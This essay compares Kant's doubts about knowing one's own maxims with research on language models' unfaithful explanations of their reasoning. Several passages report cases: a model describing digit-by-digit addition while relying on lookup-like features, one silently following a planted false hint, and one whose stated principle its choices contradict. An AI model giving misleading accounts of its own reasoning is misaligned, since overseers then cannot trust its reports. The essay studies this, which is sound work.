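# Kant on not knowing one's own maxims, and language models' unfaithful explanations of themselves

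## Maxims, stated reasons and the problem of matching them

In the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a maxim is the principle on which a person acts. Kant judged people by their maxims, but he also held that nobody can be certain which maxim moved them, however honestly they examine themselves. For example, a shopkeeper charges a child the same price he charges everyone else. When a neighbour asks why, he says it would be wrong to cheat someone who cannot tell a fair price from an unfair one. The neighbour knows what he did and the reason he gave, but she cannot directly observe what moved him. A shopkeeper who cared only about his reputation would charge the same price and might well give the same answer.

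Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, raise a similar problem, but researchers can sometimes look inside them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, computed sums like 36 + 59. They found that some of the model's internal activity performed addition, while some behaved like a lookup table, with an entry for something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the method children learn, adding digit by digit and carrying. That is a valid way to add, but the explanation left out the lookup table.

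### What a maxim contains

In a footnote to his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines a maxim as "the subjective principle of the volition". It is "subjective" in that it belongs to the particular person whose will it guides, whereas a practical law would hold for every rational being. The footnote doesn't list what a maxim has to include, but Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, works out three parts from Kant's examples: the deed (the outward behaviour), the end (what the agent aims to achieve) and the incentive (what the agent takes to count in favour of the deed or the end).

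Kant's example of the shopkeeper shows why an action alone is not enough to identify the maxim behind it. Kant considers three reasons a merchant might charge everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than anyone else. He might be so fond of his customers that he cannot favour one over another. He might be prudent, since a reputation for honesty helps a busy trade. Or he might act on a principle of honesty. An onlooker would see the same price in every case, but the prudent merchant charges it as a means to a thriving business, while the honest one charges the fair price for its own sake.

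Some cases still look alike even when the maxim includes the end. Most people preserve their lives because they want to live. Kant compares them with a man who has lost all taste for life through grief and wishes for death, but keeps himself alive out of duty. Neither is preserving his life as a means to something else, so the deed and the end are the same, but the incentives differ. Mandle points out that when someone acts for a further purpose, naming the purpose usually reveals the incentive too. When someone does a thing for its own sake, the maxim has to include why it seemed worth doing.

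In full, the honest shopkeeper's maxim would be something like "I charge every customer the fair price, for no further purpose, because fairness requires it." The prudent shopkeeper's would be "I charge every customer the fair price, in order to keep my good name, because a good name is to my advantage." The exact wording matters little as long as the maxim includes the action, its purpose and the reason for it.

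Scholars disagree about whether every action has a maxim. In some passages Kant seems to treat acting on maxims as an achievement that people should strive for. Mandle reads him as holding that people always act on maxims, and cites lectures from the early 1790s in which Kant says so outright. If some acts have no maxim, the reasons people state for those acts have nothing to match.

### Acting from duty

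Kant uses the shopkeeper to distinguish acting *in conformity with* duty, which is doing what duty requires, whatever the motive, from acting *from* duty, which is doing the right thing because it is right. Both shopkeepers act in conformity with duty, so neither customer has a complaint. If the only question were whether the child got a fair deal, we would never need to know the shopkeeper's maxim.

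The maxim matters when someone wants to judge the shopkeeper himself. Kant argues in his preface that when a person does the right thing on some ground other than duty, the match with duty is "only contingent and precarious", because that ground will sometimes produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. The prudent merchant, for example, is honest only as long as honesty is profitable. Kant also argues that because other causes can produce the same good results (a price control would have served the child just as well), whatever is distinctively good about a person's will must lie in the principle behind the act.

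The best-known example here is Kant's man who helps others because he delights in spreading joy. Kant writes that such conduct deserves praise and encouragement but has no moral worth. It gains moral worth only when the man's own grief has deadened his sympathy and he goes on helping purely because he ought to. Examples like this have led some readers to think that, for Kant, only acts done against inclination have moral worth. Mandle notes that Kant later repudiated that interpretation. On a more charitable reading, Kant removes the inclination to make the example clear, since duty is then the only incentive in view.

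Real cases are rarely so clear. Kant says it is much harder to tell whether someone acted from duty when that person also has an immediate inclination to do the same thing. His own cases are clear because he tells his readers which maxim the merchant has, but nobody can tell the neighbour in the shop.

### Sincere, plausible and faithful accounts

The neighbour has the shopkeeper's avowal, a first-person statement of the reason on which the speaker acted. An avowal is sincere when the speaker believes it. The shopkeeper may fully believe that he acted from honesty and still be wrong, so even if the neighbour is satisfied that he isn't lying, she has ruled out only one way his statement could be false.

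Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an added component that writes explanations and was trained on ones written by people. The component learns to produce explanations like the ones people give, but nothing in that training ties its output to how the system reached its decision. An explanation can also be faithful without being very appealing, as when the shopkeeper admits that he was thinking of his reputation.

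Barez and colleagues ask for more. On their definition an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how these guided the decision. It can skip the fine detail, much as a shopkeeper can explain himself without mentioning his neurons. They split the demand into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance.** The steps in the explanation must make a difference. If someone could replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step was idle.
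- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must actually rest on the steps. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 and the total 30. Now someone slips into the question a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may go through the same derivation and announce 32, without a word about the hint.
- **Completeness.** The explanation must leave out no critical cause.
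- **Soundness.** The steps must meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

Barez and colleagues call the four properties jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. Soundness is better left out when the aim is to find out which maxim an agent acted on, because a report of a bad reason can still be true.

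### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model produces all its output by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, given the text so far, adding one of them to the text and repeating the process. Given the triangle question and a request to think step by step, the model first produces a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer. It writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, that the third side is 13, and so on, and then gives the answer, 30 cm. Because the chain of thought is already part of the text when the model computes the answer, it can influence the answer, and it often improves it. If the user then asks how the model got there, it generates an explanation by the same process. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it came too late to contribute to the answer, though it may still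 describe correctly what did.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model's explanation usually describes what caused its answer. They argue that explanations come from the same process as answers, and that this process has no access to information about its own workings. This argument rests on how the models are built, and it would take experiments to show how far it holds for any particular model. Their other observations are harder to dispute. The same model can give different answers and explanations when it is asked the same question again, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. An answer and the explanation shown with it are therefore separate pieces of generated text, and the explanation may not describe what caused the answer.

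Many researchers treat the chain of thought as if that guarantee existed. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chains of thought and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. By that count, 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's actual computation, either for their method or for a claim about safety. Automated classification of excerpts will get some papers wrong, but the practice would be common even if the true figure were much lower.

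### What "a model's maxim" can mean

Speaking of a model's maxim may assume too much, depending on what "maxim" means. Mandle treats a maxim as a causal law that applies to a single agent. It explains why Kant's shopkeeper charged a child the fair price, and why he would also have done so had the child been a little taller. On this view, attributing a maxim to someone does not imply that they were conscious of it, or that they deliberated at all. This part of the account applies fairly easily to a model.

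Mandle attaches a condition, however, that is harder to apply to models. The agent must be able to think about what she does, weigh reasons for and against it, and decide for herself which maxims to follow, since these capacities make her responsible for her maxims. Where they are missing, Kant would speak of laws of nature instead. A model therefore has a maxim only in the thin sense of a principle that accounts for its choices across cases. Using the word this way doesn't require supposing that the model is conscious, that it is a moral agent or that it could ever act from duty. We can still ask whether the consideration named in the model's explanation is the one its choices depend on.

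Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, thinks a machine could simulate forming maxims and then test them against Kant's formula of universal law, which permits acting only on a maxim that one could also will as a law for everyone. She agrees that AI systems lack free will and rational autonomy and so cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense. But a child who tells the truth only because her parents forbid lying does the right thing without yet being a full moral agent, and Sanwoolu thinks a machine could do something similar.

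An old objection to Kant is that this formula provides a test for maxims but no method for forming them. People use practical judgment to decide, for example, whether the maxim behind breaking a promise should mention that the promise was made under duress. Sanwoolu proposes that the transformer, the design underlying current language models, has a functional equivalent of this judgment in the mechanism that weighs each word against the others around it, which lets it distinguish the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down".

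Her illustration is an exchange with Google's Gemini. She told it that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for his maxim. Its first answer was that Harry was willing to use such an oven even though it wastes energy. When she asked for alternatives, it produced three more, including that he could not afford a better oven. Sanwoolu calls this a simulation of sensitivity to moral facts, not moral deliberation.

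Her argument gives some support to the thin usage, since it shows how to talk about machines and maxims without treating machines as moral agents. It does not show that a model's own choices follow any maxim the model can state. The maxims in the exchange were guesses about Harry, and distinguishing two senses of a word requires much less than telling which facts matter morally. The exchange does illustrate the matching problem, because Gemini found four maxims for one act and nothing in Sanwoolu's description of Harry could decide between them.

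### What it would take to settle the matter

Whether an avowal can settle which maxim an agent acted on depends a lot on what "settle" means. In the weakest sense, it means giving evidence that makes one maxim more likely than it was before. People's avowals can do that. Mandle says that if a merchant charges fair prices in many different circumstances, and his sincere account of his own deliberations is believable, observers grow more confident that he acts on the moral maxim. Models' explanations can be evidence too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they helped other models predict the explaining model's behavior, and that for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

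Settling the matter could also mean giving a reasonable person enough grounds to believe that the shopkeeper acted from honesty, even though that belief might be wrong. Explanations that help on average may not meet this standard in a single case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also describes a model that explained its choice in a dilemma involving pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation. A reader who had relied on that explanation would have been wrong about the model's principle.

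In the most demanding sense, matching a stated reason to a maxim means ruling out every other maxim that could lie behind both the deed and the words. Kant denies that we can be certain of such a match, whether the shopkeeper is judging himself or his neighbour is judging him.

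## What Kant says people can and cannot know about their own maxims

In at least three books over twelve years, Kant described limits on what people can know about their own maxims, but the limits differed slightly from book to book. The differences matter because a person can be unsure of his motives in several ways, and in some of them he still knows a good deal about those motives.

### The passages in order

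Kant opens the second part of the *Groundwork* (1785) by accepting the complaint that nobody can give a certain example of someone acting from pure duty. He adds that experience cannot establish with complete certainty that even one dutiful act has ever rested on moral grounds alone. Suppose the shopkeeper once kept to the fair price even though he lost a lot of money. He examines himself as hard as he can and finds nothing except duty that seems strong enough to have made him accept the loss. Kant thinks the shopkeeper still cannot be sure of his motive, because he may have acted on some impulse of self-love that he failed to notice, and people in his position like to credit themselves with a nobler motive than they had.

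Kant grants that most human conduct conforms with duty, but he says that anyone who looks closely at people's aims keeps finding "the dear self". He thinks a cool observer, who does not confuse the wish for goodness with goodness itself, will sometimes doubt whether there is any true virtue in the world. He expects such doubts to grow with age and experience.

Kant denies that experience can give *complete certainty* that an act rested *only* on moral grounds. Someone could accept this and still think it very likely that the shopkeeper was honest, though scholars dispute how much further Kant's scepticism went. He doesn't say that nobody acts from duty, or that people generally have no idea why they do things. He also doesn't think the doubt weakens anyone's obligations. In his example, friends owe each other pure honesty even if there has never been an honest friend.

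Eight years later, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant extended this doubt. He says in the first book that people cannot observe other people's maxims, or always observe even their own, and that the human heart deceives itself about whether its disposition is good or evil. A person's disposition is the basic stance towards morality that underlies their particular maxims. Kant makes the point most fully in the second book, where he asks whether a morally perfect human being could serve as an example to others. Onlookers could see how such a person lived and infer what he was like inwardly, but not with strict certainty. Kant adds in a parenthesis that people know themselves little better, and that self-observation cannot give them entirely certain knowledge of what their professed maxims rest on, or of how pure and stable those maxims are.

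Kant assumes here that the man can say which maxims he professes. The uncertainty is about what underlies them and whether he would hold to them under pressure.

The last of the three books is the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Renz (2021) brings together its passages on the subject in *Der Schatten der Tugend* ("The Shadow of Virtue"). Kant writes that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be fully certain that his moral intention was pure in even a single act, though he may have no doubt that the act was lawful. He adds that many people who have led long and blameless lives were merely lucky enough to escape temptation, and that they cannot tell how much moral content their conduct had. Later in the book he calls the depths of the human heart unfathomable.

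Yet in the same book Kant makes "know your heart" the first command of all duties to oneself. *The Duty of Self-Knowledge* (Ware 2009) starts from this apparent contradiction, since it would be odd to require people to know something that nobody can know. Renz answers that Kant asks people to study their own standing tendencies, such as how readily they respond to moral reasons, rather than to find out what caused each of their acts. They reach the limit of what they can know only when they try to use those tendencies to explain a particular act. On her reading, learning where that limit lies is part of the self-knowledge Kant demands.

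### Three different doubts

The shopkeeper says, "I charged the child the fair price because honesty requires it." He could be wrong about his motives in three ways.

A shopkeeper who cites honesty as his reason for charging a fair price may have acted on a different maxim altogether. Perhaps he was concerned for his good name and would have charged more if nobody could have found out. Kant has a case like this in mind when he says that covert self-love may have been the "real determining cause" of the will.

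The shopkeeper may instead have acted on honesty, but with an impure maxim. Kant uses "impurity" to mean needing incentives besides duty in order to do what duty requires. An impure shopkeeper cares about fairness but would have wavered if his reputation had not also been at stake. His claim that he acted on honesty is then true but incomplete, because it leaves out the concern for his reputation that he also depended on.

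Finally, he may be right that honesty moved him but wrong about why he holds to honesty. Perhaps he adopted it as a rule because it usually suits him, and would drop it if it stopped doing so. Kant places this deeper ground of the maxim in the person's disposition.

Which maxim someone acted on, whether their motive was pure, and what their character ultimately rests on are separate questions, though readers often treat them all as "not knowing one's motives". An answer to one need not answer the others. A neighbour who wants to know whether the shopkeeper acted on fairness or on concern for his reputation does not have to find out what the shopkeeper's character ultimately rests on. Kant's most sweeping statements are about purity and the deeper ground of character. His argument about which maxim someone acted on is narrower. Self-examination can miss a motive, so a person who finds only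 a moral one cannot be completely certain that he acted on it.

Renz makes this narrower doubt more precise by arguing that Kant must allow people direct knowledge of the maxims they hold, because otherwise they could never ask whether those maxims could serve as a law for everyone. She explains this knowledge with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. I learn whether I intend to repay a loan by thinking about the loan and deciding whether to repay it, not by searching my mind for an intention. The reasons for an act are part of how a person conceives it, so thinking the act over also makes the person aware of the reasons.

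But a person's reasons for wanting to do something need not be what leads him to do it. The shopkeeper can know, without gathering evidence, that he holds honesty as a principle and means to live by it. He can still be mistaken in thinking that he acted on it when the child came in, because knowing which maxim he professes is not enough to show that he acted on it.

### Why introspection falls short

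Ware finds two reasons for doubt in Kant, which he calls Type-1 and Type-2 opacity. The first is that introspection cannot reach the ground of a person's maxims. The second is that self-love may be at work behind what the person takes to be a nobler motive. Kant moves quickly from one to the other, but they support different conclusions.

Ware traces the limit on introspection to the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant argues there that people who look inward learn only how they appear to themselves, not what they are really like. Their senses likewise show them only how outer things appear. Renz reaches a similar limit from Kant's theory of knowledge, which holds that we can know only what we could experience, and that we could not experience a free decision to do what is right. People must be able to think of themselves as free, but they cannot observe their freedom producing a particular act.

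This limit would apply even to a shopkeeper with no vanity. It gives no reason to think that his account is probably false, or that he is more likely to err in one direction. He would see his disposition no better if he were convinced of his own wickedness than if he were convinced of his goodness. The limit is on introspection, so it does not stop him from drawing conclusions from what he has done.

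If self-love makes people want to think well of themselves, a flattering account of their motives deserves more suspicion than an embarrassing one. We would naturally doubt the shopkeeper who says he acted from honesty more than the one who admits he was thinking of his trade. Ware observes that Kant does not treat bad motives as opaque in the same way, and that this seems to rule out acting on a virtuous motive without realising it.

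Renz explains the asymmetry differently. Hopes, fears and calculations of advantage are ordinary contents of experience, so people can discover them, though not always at once. In her example, someone helps a colleague and believes she did it out of kindness. When the colleague doesn't return the favour, she is disappointed, and realises from her disappointment that she had been hoping for something in return.

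Kant's argument makes flattering accounts of one's own motives suspect, but it doesn't show that unflattering ones are true. Someone might claim a selfish motive because generosity embarrasses him, or because he likes to seem hard-headed. If he admires hard-headed people, self-love, in the sense of wanting to think well of oneself, could even explain the mistake. Experiments are needed to find out how often errors favour the nobler reason, in people or in language models.

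Some commentators take Kant to be saying that people do not know their motives because they deceive themselves. Renz thinks he means that people deceive themselves because they do not know their motives. She bases this partly on the word *dafür* in the *Groundwork*, which she reads as "instead". On her reading, people cannot establish what moved them, and instead they flatter themselves with a noble motive. She suggests that they do this because most people have never heard of Kant's limits on self-knowledge, so they feel entitled to cite their moral convictions as causes. Those convictions are also the easiest thing to find when they ask themselves why they acted.

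Ware similarly suggests in a footnote that self-deception is possible only because people lack objective knowledge of themselves. If that is right, curing the shopkeeper of vanity would make him less inclined to name honesty as his motive without good reason, but he still could not be certain, because he could not observe his own disposition.

### Being wrong about what is true but not about what one believes

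Kant did think that people cannot be mistaken about whether they really believe they are right or are only pretending to. He says so in an essay published in the journal *Berlin Monthly* (Wood 2026, *Theodicy and Honesty*) in September 1791. The essay is about theodicy, the attempt to defend God's justice against the evidence of evil. In the passage, which Ware quotes, Kant says that people can still be wrong when they judge that they are right, because that is a judgment about how things stand.

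Ware connects the contrast between truth and truthfulness, or sincerity, with Kant's account of knowledge and belief. Knowledge requires grounds that would be good enough for anyone and yields certainty, while belief requires only grounds that are good enough for the believer and yields conviction. A person can therefore be fully convinced of something without being certain of it in Kant's sense, which is why Ware sees no conflict between the theodicy essay and the passages on opacity.

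Kant is writing about judgments in general, so applying his point to motives takes a further step. The shopkeeper can be wrong in judging that he acted from honesty, but on Kant's view, if he considers the question, he cannot be wrong about whether he believes he did.

This seems right in clear cases. A shopkeeper who remembers thinking only of his reputation, and tells the neighbour that he acted from honesty, knows he is lying. The case is harder if the neighbour's question catches him unprepared and he says what shopkeepers usually say, without having thought about it. Kant offers two possibilities, really believing and only pretending, but this man isn't exactly doing either.

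Self-deception raises a more serious worry. If someone can hide a motive from himself to think well of himself, perhaps he can also persuade himself, for the same reason, that he holds a belief he doesn't. Ware replies that people have privileged access to their own beliefs and cannot rationally deny a belief they hold. Renz's account of how people know their own minds might help too, because someone can answer whether he believes something by considering whether it is true. This works better for what he believes now than for what he believed last week, which he has to remember.

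Even if Kant is right, only the speaker can be sure whether he believes what he says. The neighbour cannot look into the shopkeeper's mind, so she still has to judge whether he is lying.

### Inferring a disposition from conduct

In *Concerning the Conflict of the Good with the Evil Principle*, Kant imagines a man who has resolved to become a better person and wants to know whether the change is real. He could trust a feeling that he will never again fall so low as to love evil. Kant considers this dangerous, because people are most easily deceived by what favours their good opinion of themselves. But he also thinks that a man with no confidence in his new disposition could hardly keep it up.

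Kant has the man compare his resolution with the life he has led since. If his conduct has steadily improved over a long enough time, he may conjecture that his disposition has improved too, and can reasonably hope to keep improving. If he has made the same resolution many times and always fallen back, he has to conclude that the fault is rooted in his disposition. In both cases he infers his character from his acts, much as an onlooker would, and does not claim to see it directly.

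Kant says that we cannot be certain of our own disposition and that, as far as we can see, such certainty would not be morally good for us. Conduct is an especially poor guide to how strong a disposition is. A shopkeeper may have charged fair prices for thirty years in a town where cheats soon lose their customers. His record does not show what he would do in a place where cheating was profitable, because his honesty has never been tested. Kant's remark in the *Metaphysics of Morals* about people who are blameless only because they escaped temptation applies to him.

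Ware also asks how long is "long enough", whether a month of good deeds would do, or two years, or half a lifetime, and finds no answer in Kant. Someone who reforms shortly before death is worse off, because he has no later conduct to judge by. Kant admits that a rational estimate would leave such a person wretched.

Later in the same discussion, Kant changes the test by asking the man to imagine his whole life laid before a judge, including the parts he would rather leave out. The man then has to estimate how much of his old disposition he has cast off. Ware thinks comparing the old life with the new deals with both difficulties. A marked contrast can be evidence of a real change even when little time has passed, and it can also show that the change is likely to last.

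The second of those benefits is doubtful. Suppose the shopkeeper used to be a pedlar who cheated customers in towns he would never visit again, and became scrupulously fair once he opened a shop. Despite the sharp contrast, his interests may have changed rather than his disposition. Comparing his conduct before and after is informative only if he had similar reasons to cheat in both periods.

Ware's own objection is more serious. Someone has to decide which acts count, how to describe them and what they reveal. A man reviewing his own life makes these decisions himself, and he has the most to gain from a kind verdict. He can overlook what he did years ago or describe a calculated favour as generosity. Reasoning from conduct avoids the limit on introspection, but self-love can still distort it.

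Ware illustrates this with Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from scandal and takes this as proof that he has become a better man. He is sincere, and his evidence is something he did, not just a feeling. He admits that he spared her out of vanity, hypocrisy and curiosity only when he sees fresh stains on the portrait that records his sins. Without such a portrait, most people who make Gray's mistake would go on believing that they had reformed.

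A neighbour could try to infer the shopkeeper's maxim instead. She has less reason to flatter him than he does, but she sees less of his life. Kant suggests a generous presumption when judging others. When a man teaches goodness and his own conduct is faultless, it is "no more than right" to credit him with a pure disposition unless there is proof to the contrary. But this is a rule about treating people fairly, and the neighbour can follow it without much evidence that the shopkeeper acted from duty.

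### Conscience as judge

Kant's answer to the problem of the biased judge is conscience. In *Concerning the Conflict of the Good with the Evil Principle*, he says that a man asked to judge his own life will be severe, because nobody can bribe his own reason. Before another judge, the same man will plead human frailty, perform penances or recite confessions of faith. This is surprising, since Kant thinks that people flatter themselves whenever they can. Ware remarks that Kant seems oddly optimistic in leaving the verdict to the person whose impartiality is in question.

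Ware finds a better account in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant describes conscience as an inner court, but he recognizes that if the accused and the judge were simply the same person, the prosecutor would always lose. He therefore says that people must think of themselves as double, with one self who stands trembling in the dock and another who judges. Ware explains that the accused is the person as he is, with his mixed motives, and the judge is the person as he ought to be.

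Ware reads Kant as giving conscience two tasks. It condemns a person who fails to do what he judges to be his duty, and one who has not taken care to examine what his duty is. Kant's claim that "an erring conscience is an absurdity" belongs to the second task. Kant says I can be mistaken about whether something is my duty, but not about whether I submitted the question to my practical reason, meaning my capacity to judge what I ought to do.

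Ware uses this to repair the inference from conduct. Self-love can distort the evidence a man brings before the inner court, for instance by making him forget his worst years. But in Ware's view it cannot corrupt the man's awareness of having examined his life thoroughly. He may therefore trust that he examined it honestly, even though he cannot be certain of the result.

The argument works for the claim that one has examined oneself, since a person who has never thought about his motives can hardly believe that he has just spent an hour doing so. It is much weaker for the claim that one has done so *thoroughly*, because a person may not know that his review left something out. Ware says that the care taken is secondary to the basic awareness of having made the assessment, but a biased judge would be wrong about how careful he had been. The shopkeeper may review his whole career, feel that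 he has been hard on himself and never think of the customers he cheated as a pedlar. His conscience would acquit him of failing to examine himself, though a stricter review would have reached a different result.

Conscience is more convincing when it condemns than when it acquits. Ware quotes a passage from the *Critique of Practical Reason* in which Kant describes a man who remembers doing wrong and tries to explain it as an accident or the result of bad habits. His excuses cannot silence the accuser within him if he knows he was in his right mind at the time. Kant says that a clear conscience brings relief from anxiety but no positive joy, and Ware thinks the conviction of having examined one's life carefully may be the most anyone can hope for.

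### Sincere avowals and true ones

The shopkeeper says he charged the fair price because it would be wrong to cheat. The neighbour can ask whether he believes this, whether he has examined himself, and whether honesty in fact moved him. Kant gives the shopkeeper final authority on whether he believes it, if he has considered the matter at all. The shopkeeper can say confidently that he has examined himself, but less confidently how well. He also has evidence about his motive that others may lack, such as what he remembers thinking and how he has behaved when nobody was watching, but his believing that honesty moved him does not make it true.

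Someone can be sincere about his motives and still be wrong, as Gray was when he took himself to have reformed. A person could also avow something true without being sincere. Suppose the shopkeeper privately thinks that he cares only about money and claims honesty to impress the neighbour, when in fact he would have charged the child fairly whatever he stood to lose. If Ware is right that Kant's remarks exclude virtuous motives hidden from the agent, they seem to leave no room for such a man, but the distinction between sincerity and truth does not rule him out.

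## Choosing the standard of proof: certainty, knowledge or reasonable confidence

Scholars disagree about how strongly Kant's texts support doubt about our knowledge of our own motives, and what an avowal would have to achieve depends on the answer. If Kant thought that nobody can ever know why they did the right thing, then the neighbour could not come to know the shopkeeper's motive from his saying "I did it because cheating is wrong", however carefully he had examined himself. If Kant only thought that people cannot be completely certain, she might still learn a good deal from those words.

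### The sceptical reading

Most interpreters attribute the Opacity Thesis to Kant. Anastasia Berg, who rejects it, describes it in *Kant on moral self-opacity* (2020) as the claim that "we cannot know the ultimate grounds of our actions". Renz defends a narrow version, on which people can in principle discover the selfish causes of what they do, but can never know that a moral consideration produced a particular act. She thinks neither learning more about human nature nor seeing through one's own self-deceptions would change this.

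This is different from an ordinary lack of evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper finds his diary for the day the child came in, with a long entry about fairness. He would learn what he had been thinking, but on Renz's reading he still would not know that the thought of fairness made him charge the fair price.

Renz bases the limit on Kant's account of freedom. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* Kant claims to have shown only that free causes would not contradict nature. He says he has not proved that there are any, or even that they are possible. He goes further in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where people's awareness of the moral law, which he calls a fact of reason, assures them that they are free. Renz points out that this assurance is general. It lets the shopkeeper be sure that he can act from honesty, but not that he did so when the child came in.

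### Berg's objection

Berg argues that a doubt this strong would make acting from duty unintelligible. On Kant's account, people act from principles that they represent to themselves and could always bring to consciousness. Acting from duty means acting with the awareness that the moral law is determining one's will. Suppose fairness affected the shopkeeper without his knowing it, the way a bad night's sleep makes him short with customers. Fairness would help explain the price he charged, but it would not have been his reason for charging it. If nobody could ever be aware of the moral law's influence, every supposedly dutiful act would be like this.

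In *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, Halper (2023) sets out the support Berg finds in Kant. Kant says that respect for the law involves consciousness that the law determines the will. He also holds that I must be able to attach "I think" to any of my thoughts, and Berg infers that the thought I act on must be accessible to me. Other scholars have argued similarly. Halper quotes Sven Bernecker's claim that practical rationality means, in part, knowing why one acts as one does.

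Berg accepts that people often misread themselves and that this worried Kant, but she denies that it makes knowledge impossible. She traces the misreading to bad action. In her account, people who act badly are pursuing happiness, which is too indefinite an end for them to represent clearly what they are doing. A shopkeeper who overcharges a child might cite the rent, then his family, then the child's carelessness, because he has no definite purpose to report. Berg thinks an honest shopkeeper can know that the moral law moved him.

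Her reading fits one part of the *Groundwork* passage on covert self-love better than another. Kant says that nobody can establish "by means of experience", and with complete certainty, that an act rested on moral grounds alone. If the honest shopkeeper knows his reason through acting on it and not through observing himself, his knowledge does not come from experience, so Kant's claim does not rule it out. But Kant adds that even the most strenuous self-examination can never "get entirely behind our covert incentives". He makes no exception for people who acted from duty, and "never" is too strong if he means only that the mistake is common.

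Halper thinks a line in the *Metaphysics of Morals* contradicts Berg outright. Kant writes that "in the case of any deed" the agent cannot see how much pure moral content his disposition had. Berg could reply that this line is about *how much*. The shopkeeper might know that fairness moved him without knowing whether it would have been enough if his reputation had not also been at stake. That reply would save only part of her view, since the shopkeeper would still not know that the moral law was the whole ground of his will.

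Halper also argues that someone can act with a principle in mind without knowing that the principle produced the act. Kant thinks that reflecting on the moral law, or on other people's noble deeds, is enough to arouse respect for the law. The shopkeeper might therefore look at the child and feel real respect for honesty, yet charge the fair price because the neighbour is standing in the doorway. He can attach "I think" to the thought of honesty, but he cannot tell from this whether the thought had any effect.

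Berg could fairly answer that this man did not act from duty, so her claim was never about him. But he may describe himself exactly as the honest man would and feel just as sure. Even if the honest man knows why he acted, the neighbour cannot tell from his avowal which of the two men she is talking to. Berg's objection works well against any reading on which people know nothing about their reasons. It is much weaker against the narrower claim Kant makes in the *Groundwork*, that nobody can be certain of having acted from duty.

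### The command to know oneself

Kant commands people to know their own hearts, including whether their actions come from a pure source. He seems to demand knowledge that he has declared out of reach, even though he also holds that people can do whatever they ought to do.

The command seems to count against Berg, even though she thinks such knowledge is possible. According to Halper, she considers self-examination unnecessary for people who act well and pointless for people who act badly, and she reads Kant's phrase "the hell of self-cognition" as a warning against it. Halper replies that in the same sentence Kant calls the descent into this hell the only path to godliness.

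According to Halper, Jeanine Grenberg answers that people have a duty to strive for self-knowledge but not to attain it. Kant says the same of moral perfection, which nobody reaches in this life. Halper objects that partial knowledge is hard to make sense of here, because a person either acted from duty or did not, and either knows it or does not. This is a problem if the aim is knowledge, but not if the aim is confidence, which comes in degrees. A shopkeeper who can remember ten occasions when honesty cost him money has better grounds for thinking himself honest than one who can remember two.

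Grenberg (2015), in *Self-deception and self-knowledge*, describes the self-deception that people are striving against. Kant was puzzled that anyone could lie to himself, since the same person would have to know the truth to hide it and not know it to be fooled. Grenberg's solution is that people still know the truth but direct their attention elsewhere. For example, a man wants to tell a lie that will let him pay off a debt. He knows that lying is wrong, but he dwells on how happy he will be and on the friends he will no longer pester for loans, until the lie looks like a kindness to them.

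If Grenberg is right, people can overcome some of their self-ignorance by looking at what they have been avoiding. She discusses Kant's example of a man who flatters himself that he reveres God's law when the only incentive he feels is fear of punishment. By noticing the fear, he could learn that his claim to a good motive is false. It is less clear that attention alone could ever confirm such a claim when it is true.

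Grenberg presents her view as a reply to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, insisting that Kant cares about self-knowledge and not just right action. Renz cites O'Neill on a different point, that Kant's ethics could not work unless people had direct knowledge of their own maxims. A shopkeeper deciding whether he may charge whatever each customer will pay has to know that this is the principle he is considering, but not what moved him last week. So someone can have the knowledge that Kant's moral test requires and still have a good deal of doubt about what moved them in the past, which is what the neighbour is asking about.

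Ware objects to both O'Neill and Grenberg that the duty is not meant to tell people how to act. He thinks it requires them to examine their characters with due care, and does not require them to establish that their actions match the principles they believe they act on.

Halper himself argues that people can know that they are moral beings with obligations, and can know where they have failed. He finds no passage in which Kant extends the Opacity Thesis to moral failure. He borrows an example of a discoverable failure from Emer O'Hagan. A woman who believes in helping people who are struggling sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door with his hands full of books and coffee. She realises that she will miss the lift if she helps, and suddenly decides that she owes him nothing because he would never go out of his way for her. O'Hagan thinks self-knowledge here means seeing what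 morality requires. Halper adds that once the woman sees she should have helped, she can easily see that she was selfish.

Halper acknowledges that his argument concerns the limits of what we can know, and that self-deception is probably the greater threat in practice. The woman at the lift may never take that small step, because she is already satisfied with her excuse.

MacKenzie (2025), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge*, asks what self-scrutiny is worth when it fails. Her example is a teacher who finds that the top five marks in a seminar have all gone to white male students. The teacher may never find out whether bias affected the grading. Asking still shows that she cares about treating her students fairly and doesn't take her own good opinion of herself as proof.

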